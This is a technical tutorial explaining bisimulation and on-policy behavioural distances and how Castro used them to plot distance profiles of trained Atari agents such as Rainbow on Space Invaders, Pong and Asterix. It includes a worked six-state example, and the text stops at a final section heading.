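# Reading a reinforcement-learning agent's representation through behavioural distances from a reference state

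## What is inside a trained agent, and what does a distance plot show?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents contain a deep neural network that turns each situation into a long list of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its action. No engineer decides what these numbers stand for, so anyone who wants to know which situations the agent treats as alike has to work it out after training.

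One way to read a trained agent's representation is to pick one situation from a game as a reference, compute how far every other situation lies from it, and plot the distances over time. The distance is usually behavioural: it is small when two situations lead to similar rewards now and later, however different they look. Castro (2019) drew such plots for agents trained on three Atari games in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. The approach belongs to explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field.

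### States, rewards and value

The basic terms are easiest to explain with a game such as Space Invaders. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which move from side to side, gradually descend and fire back.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in at one time step. In the Atari work, it consists of the last four frames the agent has received, stacked together. A single frame may show a laser bolt halfway between the aliens and the cannon, but it takes several frames in a row to show which way the bolt is moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, says that one frame is often not Markovian, meaning that it leaves out something needed to predict what comes next. The stack is still only an approximation of the game's complete state, which is in the console's memory. That memory holds only 1024 bits, according to *An Atari Model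 Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and the agent normally has no access to it.

An *action* is a joystick command. Space Invaders has six: do nothing, fire, move left, move right, move left while firing, and move right while firing. The agent usually chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats it in between. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so at this rate the agent makes fifteen decisions a second.

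The *reward* is the change in the game score since the last step. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so that a single set of training parameters would work across games with very different scores. As a result, an alien worth few points and one worth many give the same reward, and the agent cannot learn from the difference in their values.

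The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps from now enters the sum with weight γ to the power k. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), which introduces a software library with trained Atari agents, gives 0.99 as the default for DQN. An alien shot down 100 steps from now, or about seven seconds, then counts for 0.37 of one shot down immediately, and an alien shot down 500 steps from now counts for less than a hundredth. A discounted distance therefore mostly compares behaviour over the next several seconds of play.

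A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The *value* of a state, written V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Value obeys a simple recursion,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and E denotes an average over whatever is random. In words, the value of a state is the reward about to arrive plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. A DQN agent estimates Q for every action and, apart from an occasional random move, takes the action with the highest estimate.

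During training the agent stores past experience in a *replay buffer*. Each entry, called a transition, records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and trained the network on batches of 32 transitions, drawn at random because consecutive moments of a game are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient. For each transition, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. The buffer can also be used to measure distances, because any two stored transitions supply the two rewards and two next states used in a behavioural comparison.

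### From the screen to 512 numbers

A raw Atari frame is a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels. Preprocessing turns it grey and shrinks it to 84 × 84, so a state of four frames becomes a block of 28,224 numbers. Preprocessing can also remove things that matter. Mnih and colleagues noticed that if their agent received only every fourth frame of Space Invaders, the lasers became invisible because of how they blink, so they used every third frame for that game. Otherwise, the lasers would not have reached the network, and no distance computed from it could have reflected them directly. Later pipelines often merge consecutive frames to reduce flicker.

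The block of numbers then passes through the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layers of what became the common design. The first three layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. The first layer has 32 filters, each 8 pixels wide, and the next two have 64 filters each, with widths of 4 and 3. A fully connected layer then combines the filters' outputs into 512 numbers. The last layer turns those numbers into one action value per action, so there are six outputs for Space Invaders.

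The layer of 512 numbers is the penultimate layer. Its output for a state s is the agent's *representation* of that state, written φ(s), and the space of these vectors is the *latent space*. Each state of a game corresponds to a point in this space, and an episode (one game from start to finish) traces a path through it. A researcher could use an earlier layer instead, but the penultimate layer is a common choice because it is the last layer before the action values.

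An agent's representation of a state, φ(s), is all the information about the state that reaches the final layer. The term does not imply that the agent has a concept of an alien or a laser. *MICo*, by Castro, Kastner and colleagues, describes a representation as a set of features from which the agent predicts action values linearly. Each action has its own list of weights, and its value is the weighted sum of the features. Two states with identical representations therefore get identical action values, and so the same preferred action.

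However, a large gap between two representations may make no difference to what the agent does. Six lists of weights can span at most six of the 512 dimensions, so the representation can change a good deal in the remaining directions without altering any action value. Rainbow, the type of agent Castro studied, has more outputs because it estimates a whole distribution of future reward for each action, not just the average. Its choices still depend on the state only through the penultimate layer.

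### When are two states close?

A *metric* is a rule that gives every pair of objects x and y a distance d(x, y) that is never negative and meets three conditions. First, the distance is zero exactly when x and y are the same object. Second, it is the same in both directions. Third, going through another object z is never shorter than going directly, so d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y). This is called the triangle inequality. A *pseudometric* relaxes the first condition. Every object is still at distance zero from itself, but two different objects may also be at distance zero from each other.

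Behavioural comparisons need this relaxation. Castro gives the example of a small maze with an exact copy of itself on top, like a second floor, and an agent that has an even chance of switching floors with every move. Each cell and its copy are different states. Nothing the agent can earn depends on which of the two it is in, so a behavioural distance should put them at zero. Two moments of Space Invaders that differ only in the score displayed on the screen are a similar case, since the score already earned has no bearing on the rewards to come. (The formal definitions, which build a distance out of rewards and next states, refine this idea.)

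Summing the squared pixel differences between two stacks of frames gives a distance that grows with the area of the screen that changes, which has little to do with the consequences for play. If the whole block of aliens shifts slightly to the left, many pixels change but the game goes on much as before. The player can lose a life to a laser bolt just above the cannon, even though the bolt covers only a handful of pixels.

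*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) describes a sharper case from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. Surfacing refills the air supply if the submarine has a diver on board, but costs a life otherwise. Only a few pixels show whether it has picked one up, so an agent that plays well has to separate two states that look almost the same but require different actions.

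### Reading a distance profile

A *distance profile* is a curve showing the distance between the current state and a fixed *reference state* at each time step of an episode. Castro used the first state of the game as the reference, so with a true pseudometric the curve would begin at zero.

A peak in the curve is a brief rise and fall in the distance, when the states are unusually far from the reference for a few steps. On a plateau, the distance hardly changes, whatever is happening on the screen. A return to low values means that the current state resembles the reference again, in whatever respect the distance measures. Castro's plot for Space Invaders has low stretches of this kind at the starts of games and levels, as one might expect, since a new set of aliens returns the game to something like its opening. The plot also has peaks where the agent destroys an alien.

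States on a plateau are about equally far from the reference, but they may be very different from each other. If two states both lie at distance 5 from the reference, the triangle inequality allows them to be anywhere from 0 to 10 apart, just as two towns 5 kilometres from a third may be next to each other or on opposite sides of it. Low values are more informative, because two states that each lie within 0.5 of the reference can be at most 1 apart.

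Mnih and colleagues had earlier plotted a related curve, using the value their agent predicted instead of a distance, over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy had gone. Such a curve needs no reference state, but it reduces each state to a single total of expected reward. Two states can therefore have the same value even if one leads to a reward now and the other to a somewhat larger reward later. A behavioural distance that compares rewards step by step would separate them.

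Distance profiles are meant to show what the agent tells apart without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. Earlier methods needed more guidance. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, mapped 120,000 game states, placing states close together when their 512-number vectors were similar. To interpret the map, they coloured it by features such as the player's position or the number of lives left, some of which they had to extract by hand for each game. A distance profile requires only a recorded game and a reference state. If the curve jumps when an alien dies and stays flat while the aliens march, this could be read as a sign that the death matters to the agent and the marching does not.

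But the jump could have other explanations, and the curve alone cannot show which is right. The score also rises when an alien dies, so a distance built from rewards may jump then whether or not the event is special in the agent's representation. If an additional network estimates the distance, the curve also depends on what that network has learned to extract from the representation, which may not be what the agent uses to choose actions.

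How much the doubt matters depends on which of three distances a researcher has plotted. *Raw latent distance* is the Euclidean or angular distance between two representation vectors, φ(s) and φ(t), with no further training. The *output of a metric network* is an estimate of behavioural distance from a small separate network, ψ, which takes the two representations as input and is trained after the agent. *Distance in a representation trained to be behavioural* is also a distance between the vectors themselves, but in an agent whose training, as in MICo, explicitly pushed those distances to match differences in behaviour. Castro's Atari plots show the output of a metric network.

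## What makes two states behaviourally far apart?

Castro's metric network estimates a behavioural distance that has an exact definition, and some features of a distance profile follow from that definition alone. The definition came from the stricter question of when two states count as behaviourally the same.

### States with the same future

Computer scientists answer this question with a *bisimulation relation*, which they developed to decide when two processes behave identically. In their slides *Representation learning via metrics*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) trace it to work by Milner and Park in the 1970s and 1980s, and date the reinforcement-learning version to 2003. That version applies to a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an environment. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state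 s, and a distribution P(s, a) that gives the probability of each possible next state.

Suppose someone sorts all the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

- The rewards are equal: R(s, a) = R(t, a).
- For every class, action a has the same chance of leading into that class from s as from t.

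The second condition concerns classes, so s and t need not lead to the same next states. In the two-storey maze from the previous section, a cell and its copy on the other floor can share a class. Moving left from either one leads with equal probability to the neighbouring cell or its copy, which also share a class.

The definition is circular because it uses the classes to determine which states belong together, so many sortings satisfy it. The trivial sorting, which puts every state in its own class, always does. Two states are *bisimilar* if at least one bisimulation relation puts them in the same class. To find all the bisimilar pairs, one can start with every state in a single class and repeatedly split any class whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching the current classes, until no such class remains.

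Two states are either bisimilar or not, so a tiny difference in transition probabilities can stop them from being bisimilar. Suppose state v gives a small reward once and state u never gives any. State s leads to v with probability 0.50 and otherwise to u, while state t leads to v with probability 0.51 and otherwise to u. However small the reward in v, s and t are not bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, use an example much like this one to argue for a measure of how nearly bisimilar two states are. Such a measure is needed in practice because transition probabilities usually come from data, and two estimates will hardly ever agree exactly.

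### From equivalence to distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the two conditions with two differences and added them up. In the notation of later papers, their *bisimulation metric* is the distance d that satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a); d) ]

for every pair of states. For each action, the formula takes the difference between the immediate rewards and adds γ times the distance between the two distributions of next states. It then keeps the action with the largest total. The distance is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar.

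W is the *Wasserstein distance*, also called the Kantorovich distance. It measures how much work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another. We can picture the first distribution as sand spread over the states in proportion to their probabilities, and the second as the arrangement we want. A transport plan specifies how much sand moves from each state to each other state. The work of moving sand from x to y is the amount moved times d(x, y), and W is the smallest total work of any plan that produces the second arrangement.

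In the example above, the distribution for t has 0.01 more at v and 0.01 less at u than the distribution for s, so the optimal plan moves 0.01 of the sand from u to v. If v gives a reward of 1 and then leads to u, then d(u, v) = 1, and the amount moved times the distance is 0.01. Neither s nor t gives a reward. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which makes them very close but not bisimilar.

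*Total variation* is a simpler way to compare distributions. It measures how much probability has to move, regardless of how far. But if action a leads with certainty from s to one state and from t to another, the total variation is 1, even when those two next states are nearly equivalent. Ferns and colleagues tested a metric related to total variation on a small grid world, merging states that lay within a given tolerance of each other. This metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high values of γ, raising the tolerance led abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them.

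Their original formula also weights each term, and the natural weights are 1 − γ for rewards and γ for next states. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, these weights keep every distance between 0 and 1. Castro leaves out the weight on rewards, and this omission multiplies every distance by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The difference matters when comparing distances with values because, as the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the weighted metric bounds differences in optimal value only after rescaling.

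### Why the recursion has one solution

Exactly one distance satisfies the formula for d. This needs a proof because d appears on both sides, and the argument is the same one that shows a policy has a single value function.

Suppose two people each fill in a table with guesses at the distance between every two states, and their tables differ by at most ε in any entry. Each person then uses the right-hand side of the formula to calculate a new table. The reward differences are the same in both calculations. A transport plan moves one unit of sand in total, so its cost differs by at most ε between the two original tables, and so does the minimum cost over all plans. Multiplying by γ reduces this difference to at most γε, and taking the largest value over actions cannot increase it. Each pass through the formula therefore multiplies the largest difference between the two tables by at most γ.

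The formula therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated passes approach it from any starting table (Banach's fixed-point theorem). There cannot be two solutions because the formula leaves a solution unchanged, so two would stay the same distance apart, but the formula brings any two tables closer together. If the starting table is all zeros, the first pass gives the differences in immediate reward, the second also covers the next step, and so on. By the error bound that Ferns and colleagues give, 44 passes are enough to bring the error to within 1% of the largest possible distance when γ is 0.9, and 459 are enough when γ is 0.99.

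The argument requires γ to be less than 1. Consider two states that always give zero reward and always lead back to themselves. With γ = 1, the formula reduces to d(s, t) = d(s, t), which is true for any distance. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) handles this case by defining the distance as the outcome of a game, though that distance can still be infinite. The Atari work avoids the problem by using γ = 0.99.

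Each pass takes a lot of computation because it requires an optimal transport plan for every pair of states and every action. Castro and colleagues estimate that the total computation grows in practice with the fifth power of the number of states. The method also requires a complete list of the states, which nobody can write out for an Atari game.

### The trouble with the worst action

The game that Zurek and colleagues describe also helps show what the bisimulation metric measures. Two players, a challenger and a matcher, start from a pair of states. The challenger picks an action in one of them to expose a difference between the two. In the game for the original metric, the matcher must take the same action in the other state and can choose only how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and play moves on to the next pair. The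 distance between the starting states is the challenger's expected discounted total when both players play as well as possible.

The challenger can pick actions that no sensible agent would take. For example, two states of Space Invaders might both have the cannon on its last life and differ only in that a laser bolt is about to hit it in one of them. A good agent would dodge the bolt and score about as much as it would from the other state. But the challenger can choose to stand still, which ends the game only in the state with the bolt, so the distance includes all the reward the agent would have lost.

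Castro gives a two-state example in which this pessimism makes the distance useless as a guide to good behaviour. The best action is a in state s and b in state t. With γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K, where K is the size of a reward, yet the distance between them is also 10K. This happens if, for instance, the agent always stays where it is, action a gives a reward of K in s and nothing in t, and action b gives nothing in s and K in t. An agent that always takes the better action then receives K at every step from either state, and K + 0.9K + 0.81K + … adds up to 10K. The metric compares the two states under the same action. Whichever action that is, the rewards differ by K at every step, so the distance also adds up to 10K. Since K can be any size, two equally good states can be arbitrarily far apart.

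Part of the problem in this example is that only actions with the same name are compared. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden relaxed this requirement in *lax bisimulation*, which lets the matcher answer with any action. Action a in s then pairs with action b in t, and the distance falls to zero. But the challenger can still pick a terrible action. If s had an action that lost a large reward and t had nothing comparable, the lax distance would be large even for an agent that never took that action.

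Castro's small grid world also shows the effect of matching actions by name. It has 31 cells, with a reward of 1 for entering a goal cell and −1 for moving towards a wall. One cell is a passage between two rooms. The cells furthest from it in bisimulation distance are in the bottom row of the upper room, directly next to it. The same action can move the agent into a free cell from one cell and run it into a wall from a neighbouring one, and this difference in reward alone puts the two cells at least 1 apart.

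### Following the agent's own policy

To describe one particular agent, it makes more sense to compare only what happens when that agent is playing. Castro therefore defined an *on-policy bisimulation metric*. Write R^π(s) for the average reward in state s when policy π chooses the action, and P^π(s) for the resulting distribution of next states. The on-policy distance satisfies

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W(P^π(s), P^π(t); d^π).

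The on-policy distance no longer takes a maximum over actions or requires the actions in s and t to have the same name. The argument from the previous sections still applies, so the solution is again unique. In the two-state example, a policy that takes a in s and b in t earns K at every step from both states, so the on-policy distance between them is 0.

The on-policy distance can be larger than the bisimulation distance, even though the latter is based on the worst case. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states x and y whose bisimulation distance is 1/(1 − γ), and a policy for which their values differ by k/(1 − γ), where k can be arbitrarily large. These figures arise if the agent always stays where it is, action a gives a reward of k in both states, and action b gives 0 in x and 1 in y. Taking the same action in both states produces a reward difference of at most 1, but a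 policy that takes b in x and a in y receives nothing in x and k per step in y. The bisimulation metric limits how much *optimal* values can differ, so it is little help with an agent whose policy is not optimal, and a trained Atari agent's policy may well not be.

The on-policy metric does come with a guarantee for the policy in question. For any two states,

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t).

Two states differ in value by at most the distance between them. Castro proves this by induction. Let Vₙ(s) be the expected discounted reward over the next n steps from state s, and let dₙ be the table of distances after n passes through the formula, starting from zeros. The induction shows that |Vₙ(s) − Vₙ(t)| ≤ dₙ(s, t) for every pair of states and every n.

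1. For n = 0, both sides are zero.
2. Assume the inequality holds for n. The (n + 1)-step value of s is its reward plus γ times the average of Vₙ over its next states, and the same goes for t. So Vₙ₊₁(s) and Vₙ₊₁(t) differ by at most |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| plus γ times the difference between those two averages.
3. Take any transport plan between the two distributions of next states. It pairs every bit of probability at a next state s′ with an equal bit at a next state t′, so the difference between the two averages is the average of Vₙ(s′) − Vₙ(t′) over these pairs. By the assumption, this is no more than the average of dₙ(s′, t′), which is the cost of the plan.
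4. Step 3 holds for every plan, including the cheapest, whose cost is W(P^π(s), P^π(t); dₙ). The values Vₙ₊₁(s) and Vₙ₊₁(t) therefore differ by at most |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W(P^π(s), P^π(t); dₙ), which is exactly dₙ₊₁(s, t).

As n grows, Vₙ approaches V^π and dₙ approaches d^π, so the inequality holds for them too.

The guarantee applies only to the true values under the policy. An agent's network estimates these values, and its estimates for two states can differ by more than the true distance between them. States that are close together must have similar true values, but states that are far apart can also have equal values.

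### When nothing is random

Castro designed his methods for *deterministic* environments, in which each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If the policy is deterministic as well, each state has exactly one future, and the Wasserstein distance becomes trivial. All the sand in each pile then sits at a single state. There is only one way to move it, and the cost is the distance between the two states. Writing s₁ for the state that follows s under the policy and r(s) for the reward on the way there, the recursion becomes

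d^π(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ d^π(s₁, t₁).

This looks much like the recursion for value, V(s) = r(s) + γV(s₁), but with a pair of states in place of a single state and a difference between rewards in place of a reward. Methods for learning values can therefore be adapted to learn distances.

The same formula applies to the pair (s₁, t₁), to the pair after that, and so on. Substituting each one into the last gives

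d^π(s, t) = |r₀ − q₀| + γ|r₁ − q₁| + γ²|r₂ − q₂| + …,

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent will collect from s, and q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on are those it will collect from t. After n substitutions, what remains is γⁿ times the distance between two later states. This shrinks to nothing, because distances cannot exceed a fixed limit. (If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no step can contribute a difference of more than 2, so the limit is 2/(1 − γ), or 200 when γ is 0.99.)

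In a deterministic game with a deterministic policy, the behavioural distance between two states is the discounted sum of the absolute differences between their rewards at each future step. Because the distance depends only on these rewards, two states are at distance zero if the agent collects the same rewards at the same times, even if it acts quite differently in them. A distance based on actions would separate such states.

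When the environment is random, comparing the average reward at each step is not enough. Suppose s leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward −1, and t leads to a state with reward 0. Both futures have an average reward of zero at every step. But whichever state follows s, its reward differs by 1 from that of the state that follows t, so the distance between s and t is γ. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) shows that the distance is the smallest expected discounted sum of reward differences over all ways of matching the two random futures one step at a time. Other distances avoid this minimisation, but with a drawback discussed later.

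### Why timing matters

The difference in value between the same two states is

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| = |(r₀ − q₀) + γ(r₁ − q₁) + γ²(r₂ − q₂) + …|.

The value difference between s and t uses the same terms as the distance, but takes the absolute value of their total instead of each term. If s gives more reward at one step and t gives more at another, the differences can therefore cancel in the value difference but not in the distance. For example, let γ be 0.9 and compare a state whose only reward is 0.9, received immediately, with one whose only reward is 1, received a step later. Both have a value of 0.9, so the value difference is zero. The distance is 0.9 for the first step plus 0.9 × 1 for the second, or 1.8. The two measures agree only if one state gives at least as much reward as the other at every step, so that no differences cancel.

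The distance is very sensitive to small shifts in time. If two states differ only in that one gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives it one step later, then with γ = 0.99 their values differ by only 0.01, but the distance between them is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. In Space Invaders, that delay would correspond to an alien dying a fifteenth of a second later. If the delay is 100 steps, the value difference grows to 0.63 but the distance falls to 1.37. This happens because the distance compares rewards step by step, so the same reward arriving at different times counts as two differences, and a longer delay only reduces the weight of the later one.

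This affects how to read a distance profile. Two successive states of a game usually look almost identical on the screen and have similar values, but the distance between them can be large if many separate rewards lie ahead, because their reward sequences are the same sequence shifted by one step.

### A six-state chain

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. States x0 to x5 follow one another in order, and after x5 comes an end state that never gives any reward. Leaving either x2 or x5 gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. The agent has no choices to make, and γ is 0.9. The reference state is x0.

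In the table, step 0 is the move the agent is about to make, step 1 is the one after it, and so on.

| Current state | Steps at which a reward arrives | Value | Distance from x0 | Value difference from x0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 2 and 5 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 and 4 | 1.56 | 2.96 | 0.16 |
| x2 | 0 and 3 | 1.73 | 3.13 | 0.33 |
| x3 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
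| x5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| End | none | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The distance between x0 and x2 adds up the steps at which exactly one of them receives a reward, discounted by 0.9 per step. These are steps 2 and 5 for x0 and steps 0 and 3 for x2, so the distance is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 3.13. The value difference uses the same terms but subtracts those of x0 from those of x2, which gives 1 − 0.9² + 0.9³ − 0.9⁵ = 0.33.

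The distance from x0 peaks at x2, just before the first reward, and drops to 0.59 at x3, just after it. The next reward is two steps away from both x3 and x0, so those two rewards match. The remaining distance comes from the second reward ahead of x0, which has no counterpart at x3. The distance then climbs to a second peak of 2.40 at x5, just before the second reward, and falls to 1.40 at the end.

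The value difference rises after each reward, from 0.33 to 0.59 and then from 0.40 to 1.40, while the distance falls. The two measures agree at x3 and at the end state because x0 has at least as much reward ahead of it at every step as either of those states, so no reward differences cancel.

Value itself does respond to the rewards. The value column peaks at x2 and x5 and drops after each, much like the curve Mnih and colleagues plotted for Seaquest. The peaks disappear only when one takes the absolute difference from the value of x0.

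The distance curve also changes away from rewards. It rises from 0 to 2.96 on the first move, from x0 to x1, before any reward has arrived, because both rewards are now one step nearer and no longer line up with those ahead of x0. The most noticeable feature of the curve is the drop after the first reward, and its depth depends on the spacing of the rewards. If the second reward came one step later, the distance would fall only from 3.00 to 2.07, because the reward ahead of x3 would no longer coincide with one ahead of x0. Measuring from another state would also change the curve.

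Even this short chain produces a pattern that Castro saw in Space Invaders, where the distance from the opening state peaks when the agent destroys an alien. The chain has no neural network or representation, and its peaks come entirely from the timing of the rewards.

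## How were distances measured in trained Atari agents, and what did they show?

Distance profiles of trained agents go back to a paper that Castro released in 2019 and published at the AI conference AAAI in April 2020. Its main aim was to estimate bisimulation metrics in environments with far too many states to list, rather than to interpret agents. Castro believed that nobody had used neural networks for this before. Atari games served as a large test case, and Castro plotted the distances to check whether the estimates made sense.

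### From a table of distances to a network

Castro's first method still uses a table with one entry for every pair of states, but it fills the table from experience instead of working through all the pairs on every pass. All entries start at zero. The method repeatedly draws two transitions that share an action a, one starting in state s and the other in state t, and calculates

|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ d(s′, t′),

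where s′ and t′ are the next states and d(s′, t′) is the current entry for that pair. If the result is larger than the entry for s and t, it replaces that entry. Otherwise nothing changes.

Castro proves that in a deterministic environment the entries converge to the exact bisimulation distances if every pair of transitions has some chance of coming up at each draw. The entries start at zero, and an update computed from entries that are not overestimates never produces an overestimate. The entries cannot stay too small forever, because the action that best separates two states keeps coming up. For the on-policy metric, the two transitions use whatever actions the policy takes in s and t, which may differ.

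A table of distances between pairs of states works for a small maze, but an Atari agent rarely encounters the same pair twice, so most entries would never get a useful update. Castro therefore replaced the table with the metric network ψ. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so ψ can estimate distances for pairs that never came up in training.

### Training on Atari games

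The agents came from the Dopamine library. Castro chose Rainbow, the best-performing type available, and used its penultimate layer as the representation φ. The method assumes a deterministic game, which ruled out agents trained with *sticky actions*, where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Dopamine had agents trained without sticky actions only for Space Invaders, Pong and Asterix.

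For each game, Castro loaded the trained agent and let it play in evaluation mode, storing its transitions in a replay buffer. Castro began training ψ once the buffer held 10,000 transitions (about eleven minutes of play), while the agent kept playing and adding to the buffer. Training changed only the weights of ψ, so the agent and its representation stayed the same.

The metric network is very small, with about 16,700 adjustable weights. It takes two vectors of 512 numbers, placed end to end, and passes them through two hidden layers of 16 units each. Nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which reduces the 1,024 numbers to 16.

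Each training step drew 128 transitions and paired each one with every transition in the batch, including itself, which gives 16,384 pairs. For each pair of different transitions, the network's output should match a target,

T(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ ψ⁻(φ(s₁), φ(t₁)).

The target T(s, t) is the on-policy formula for a deterministic game, with the network's estimate in place of the unknown distance between the next states s₁ and t₁. The training loss is the squared difference between ψ(φ(s), φ(t)) and T(s, t), averaged over the pairs. When a transition is paired with itself, the target is zero.

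For example, suppose the agent is about to destroy an alien in s but not in t, so the rewards differ by 1. If the network puts the next two states 10 apart, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If ψ currently gives 9 for s and t, training raises its output towards 10.9.

The targets for ψ come from an older copy of the network, ψ⁻, which Castro replaced with the current version every 500 steps. If ψ supplied its own targets, every adjustment would also move the targets, and errors could compound. DQN agents also take their targets from an older copy when they learn action values.

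Each replacement is roughly equivalent to one pass through the formula. Castro trained ψ for about 600,000 steps, enough for 1,200 replacements. An exact calculation with γ = 0.99 needs 459 passes to come within 1% of the largest possible distance, so the training was long enough in principle. Castro found that the estimates became stable about halfway through training, but they could still be wrong because a small network may be unable to fit its targets closely.

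An untrained network outputs arbitrary numbers, which the targets would pass on to ψ. Castro therefore multiplied the ψ⁻ term by a factor β that started at 0 and grew towards 1, so that ψ first learned differences in immediate reward and gradually included differences in later rewards. He increased β "by a factor of 0.99" each time he replaced the older copy, which presumably means that the gap between β and 1 shrank by 1%. In that case β reached 0.5 after about 35,000 steps and 0.99 after about 230,000. A common measure of how far ahead a discounted sum extends is 1/(1 − γβ), which is 2 steps when β is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.99 and 100 when it is 1.

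### A check against exact distances

There were no exact distances for the Atari games to compare with the estimates, so Castro tested the training method on the 31-cell grid world described earlier, where the table method gives the true bisimulation metric. Here ψ received the x and y coordinates of two cells instead of an agent's representations, and had a single hidden layer of 729 units.

The test used the metric that compares all actions, so only pairs of transitions with the same action counted. As in the table method, the target was the larger of the newly calculated distance and the current estimate. This is safe in a table, where no entry can exceed the true distance. But a network's estimates can start or drift too high, and taking the maximum then keeps them there. Castro noticed this tendency to overestimate and stopped training after 2,500 steps.

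Castro measured two kinds of error over 10 independent runs. The absolute error is the largest gap between ψ's estimate and the true distance for any pair of cells. The normalised error divides each full set of distances by its overall size, so it compares only their proportions. If ψ gave half the true distance for every pair, the normalised error would be zero. Castro included it because the absolute error has no guaranteed limit and because relative distances are usually what matters in practice. They are what matters in a distance profile, where the reader looks at the shape of the curve.

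The results are plotted as curves over the course of training, and Castro judged the final solution "reasonable". Normalised errors can look misleadingly small. Dividing by the overall size of the 31 × 31 = 961 distances leaves a typical distance of only about 0.03, so an error of 0.01 would be a third of a typical distance.

The stated length of training is also puzzling. Training for 2,500 steps with a replacement every 500 allows only five replacements, so β, with its growth factor of 0.9, would reach at most 0.41. The estimates could then account for only the next few steps of the game, while the true distances used γ = 0.99. The configuration file in the appendix lists 240,000 iterations, enough for 480 replacements, and Castro does not explain the difference.

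In a second version of the test, Castro added random noise to the coordinates, so that each cell became a small cloud of points. The errors hardly changed, and the noise seemed to help. He then drew 100 points from each cell and grouped them by their estimated distances. Points near the goals tended to form one group, and points further away formed others. The passage between the two rooms formed its own group. This fits the exact metric, in which the passage is far from some of the cells next to it, and suggests that ψ had learned more than physical proximity.

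The grid world shows that a network trained this way can learn a behavioural distance, at least in its proportions. It is much weaker evidence that the Atari distances are accurate, because those used the on-policy metric, a different network and a learned representation of 512 numbers instead of two coordinates. The on-policy metric probably helps, since its target does not take a maximum and so cannot preserve overestimates in the same way. Castro could have computed exact on-policy distances for the grid world by fixing a policy and filling in the table, but he reports no comparison of learned distances with them.

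### What the profiles looked like

For each game, Castro used the first state as the reference and plotted distances from it over the first 500 steps of one evaluation run, or about 33 seconds of play. Castro also published videos.

In Space Invaders, the distance from the reference state is low at the starts of games and levels and peaks when the agent destroys an alien. Castro points out these jumps in a blog post about the work, *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic MDPs*. He also sorted the frames by distance and found that the furthest ones typically showed the agent about to be killed. He concluded that the learned metric captures more meaningful differences than those between pixels.

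In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent gets a reward of 1 when its opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it. Castro's profile for this game peaks when the agent scores. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal lanes, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The profile for Asterix plateaus when the agent is not moving.

A second curve in the appendix plots shows the Rainbow agent's estimate of how much the current state differs in value from the reference. It is a partial check on ψ. Two states cannot differ in true value by more than their true on-policy distance, so if the value curve rises above the distance curve, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, or the two networks learned from rewards on different scales. If the distance curve stays above the value curve, the distance estimates could still be far too high.

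A researcher can plot the value curve without training a metric network, so if it had the same peaks as the distance curve, there would be less reason to use ψ. In the six-state chain, the two measures moved in opposite directions after each reward, so comparing them at the moments when aliens die would be informative. Castro prints both curves but comments only on the distances.

### How much does the timing of rewards explain?

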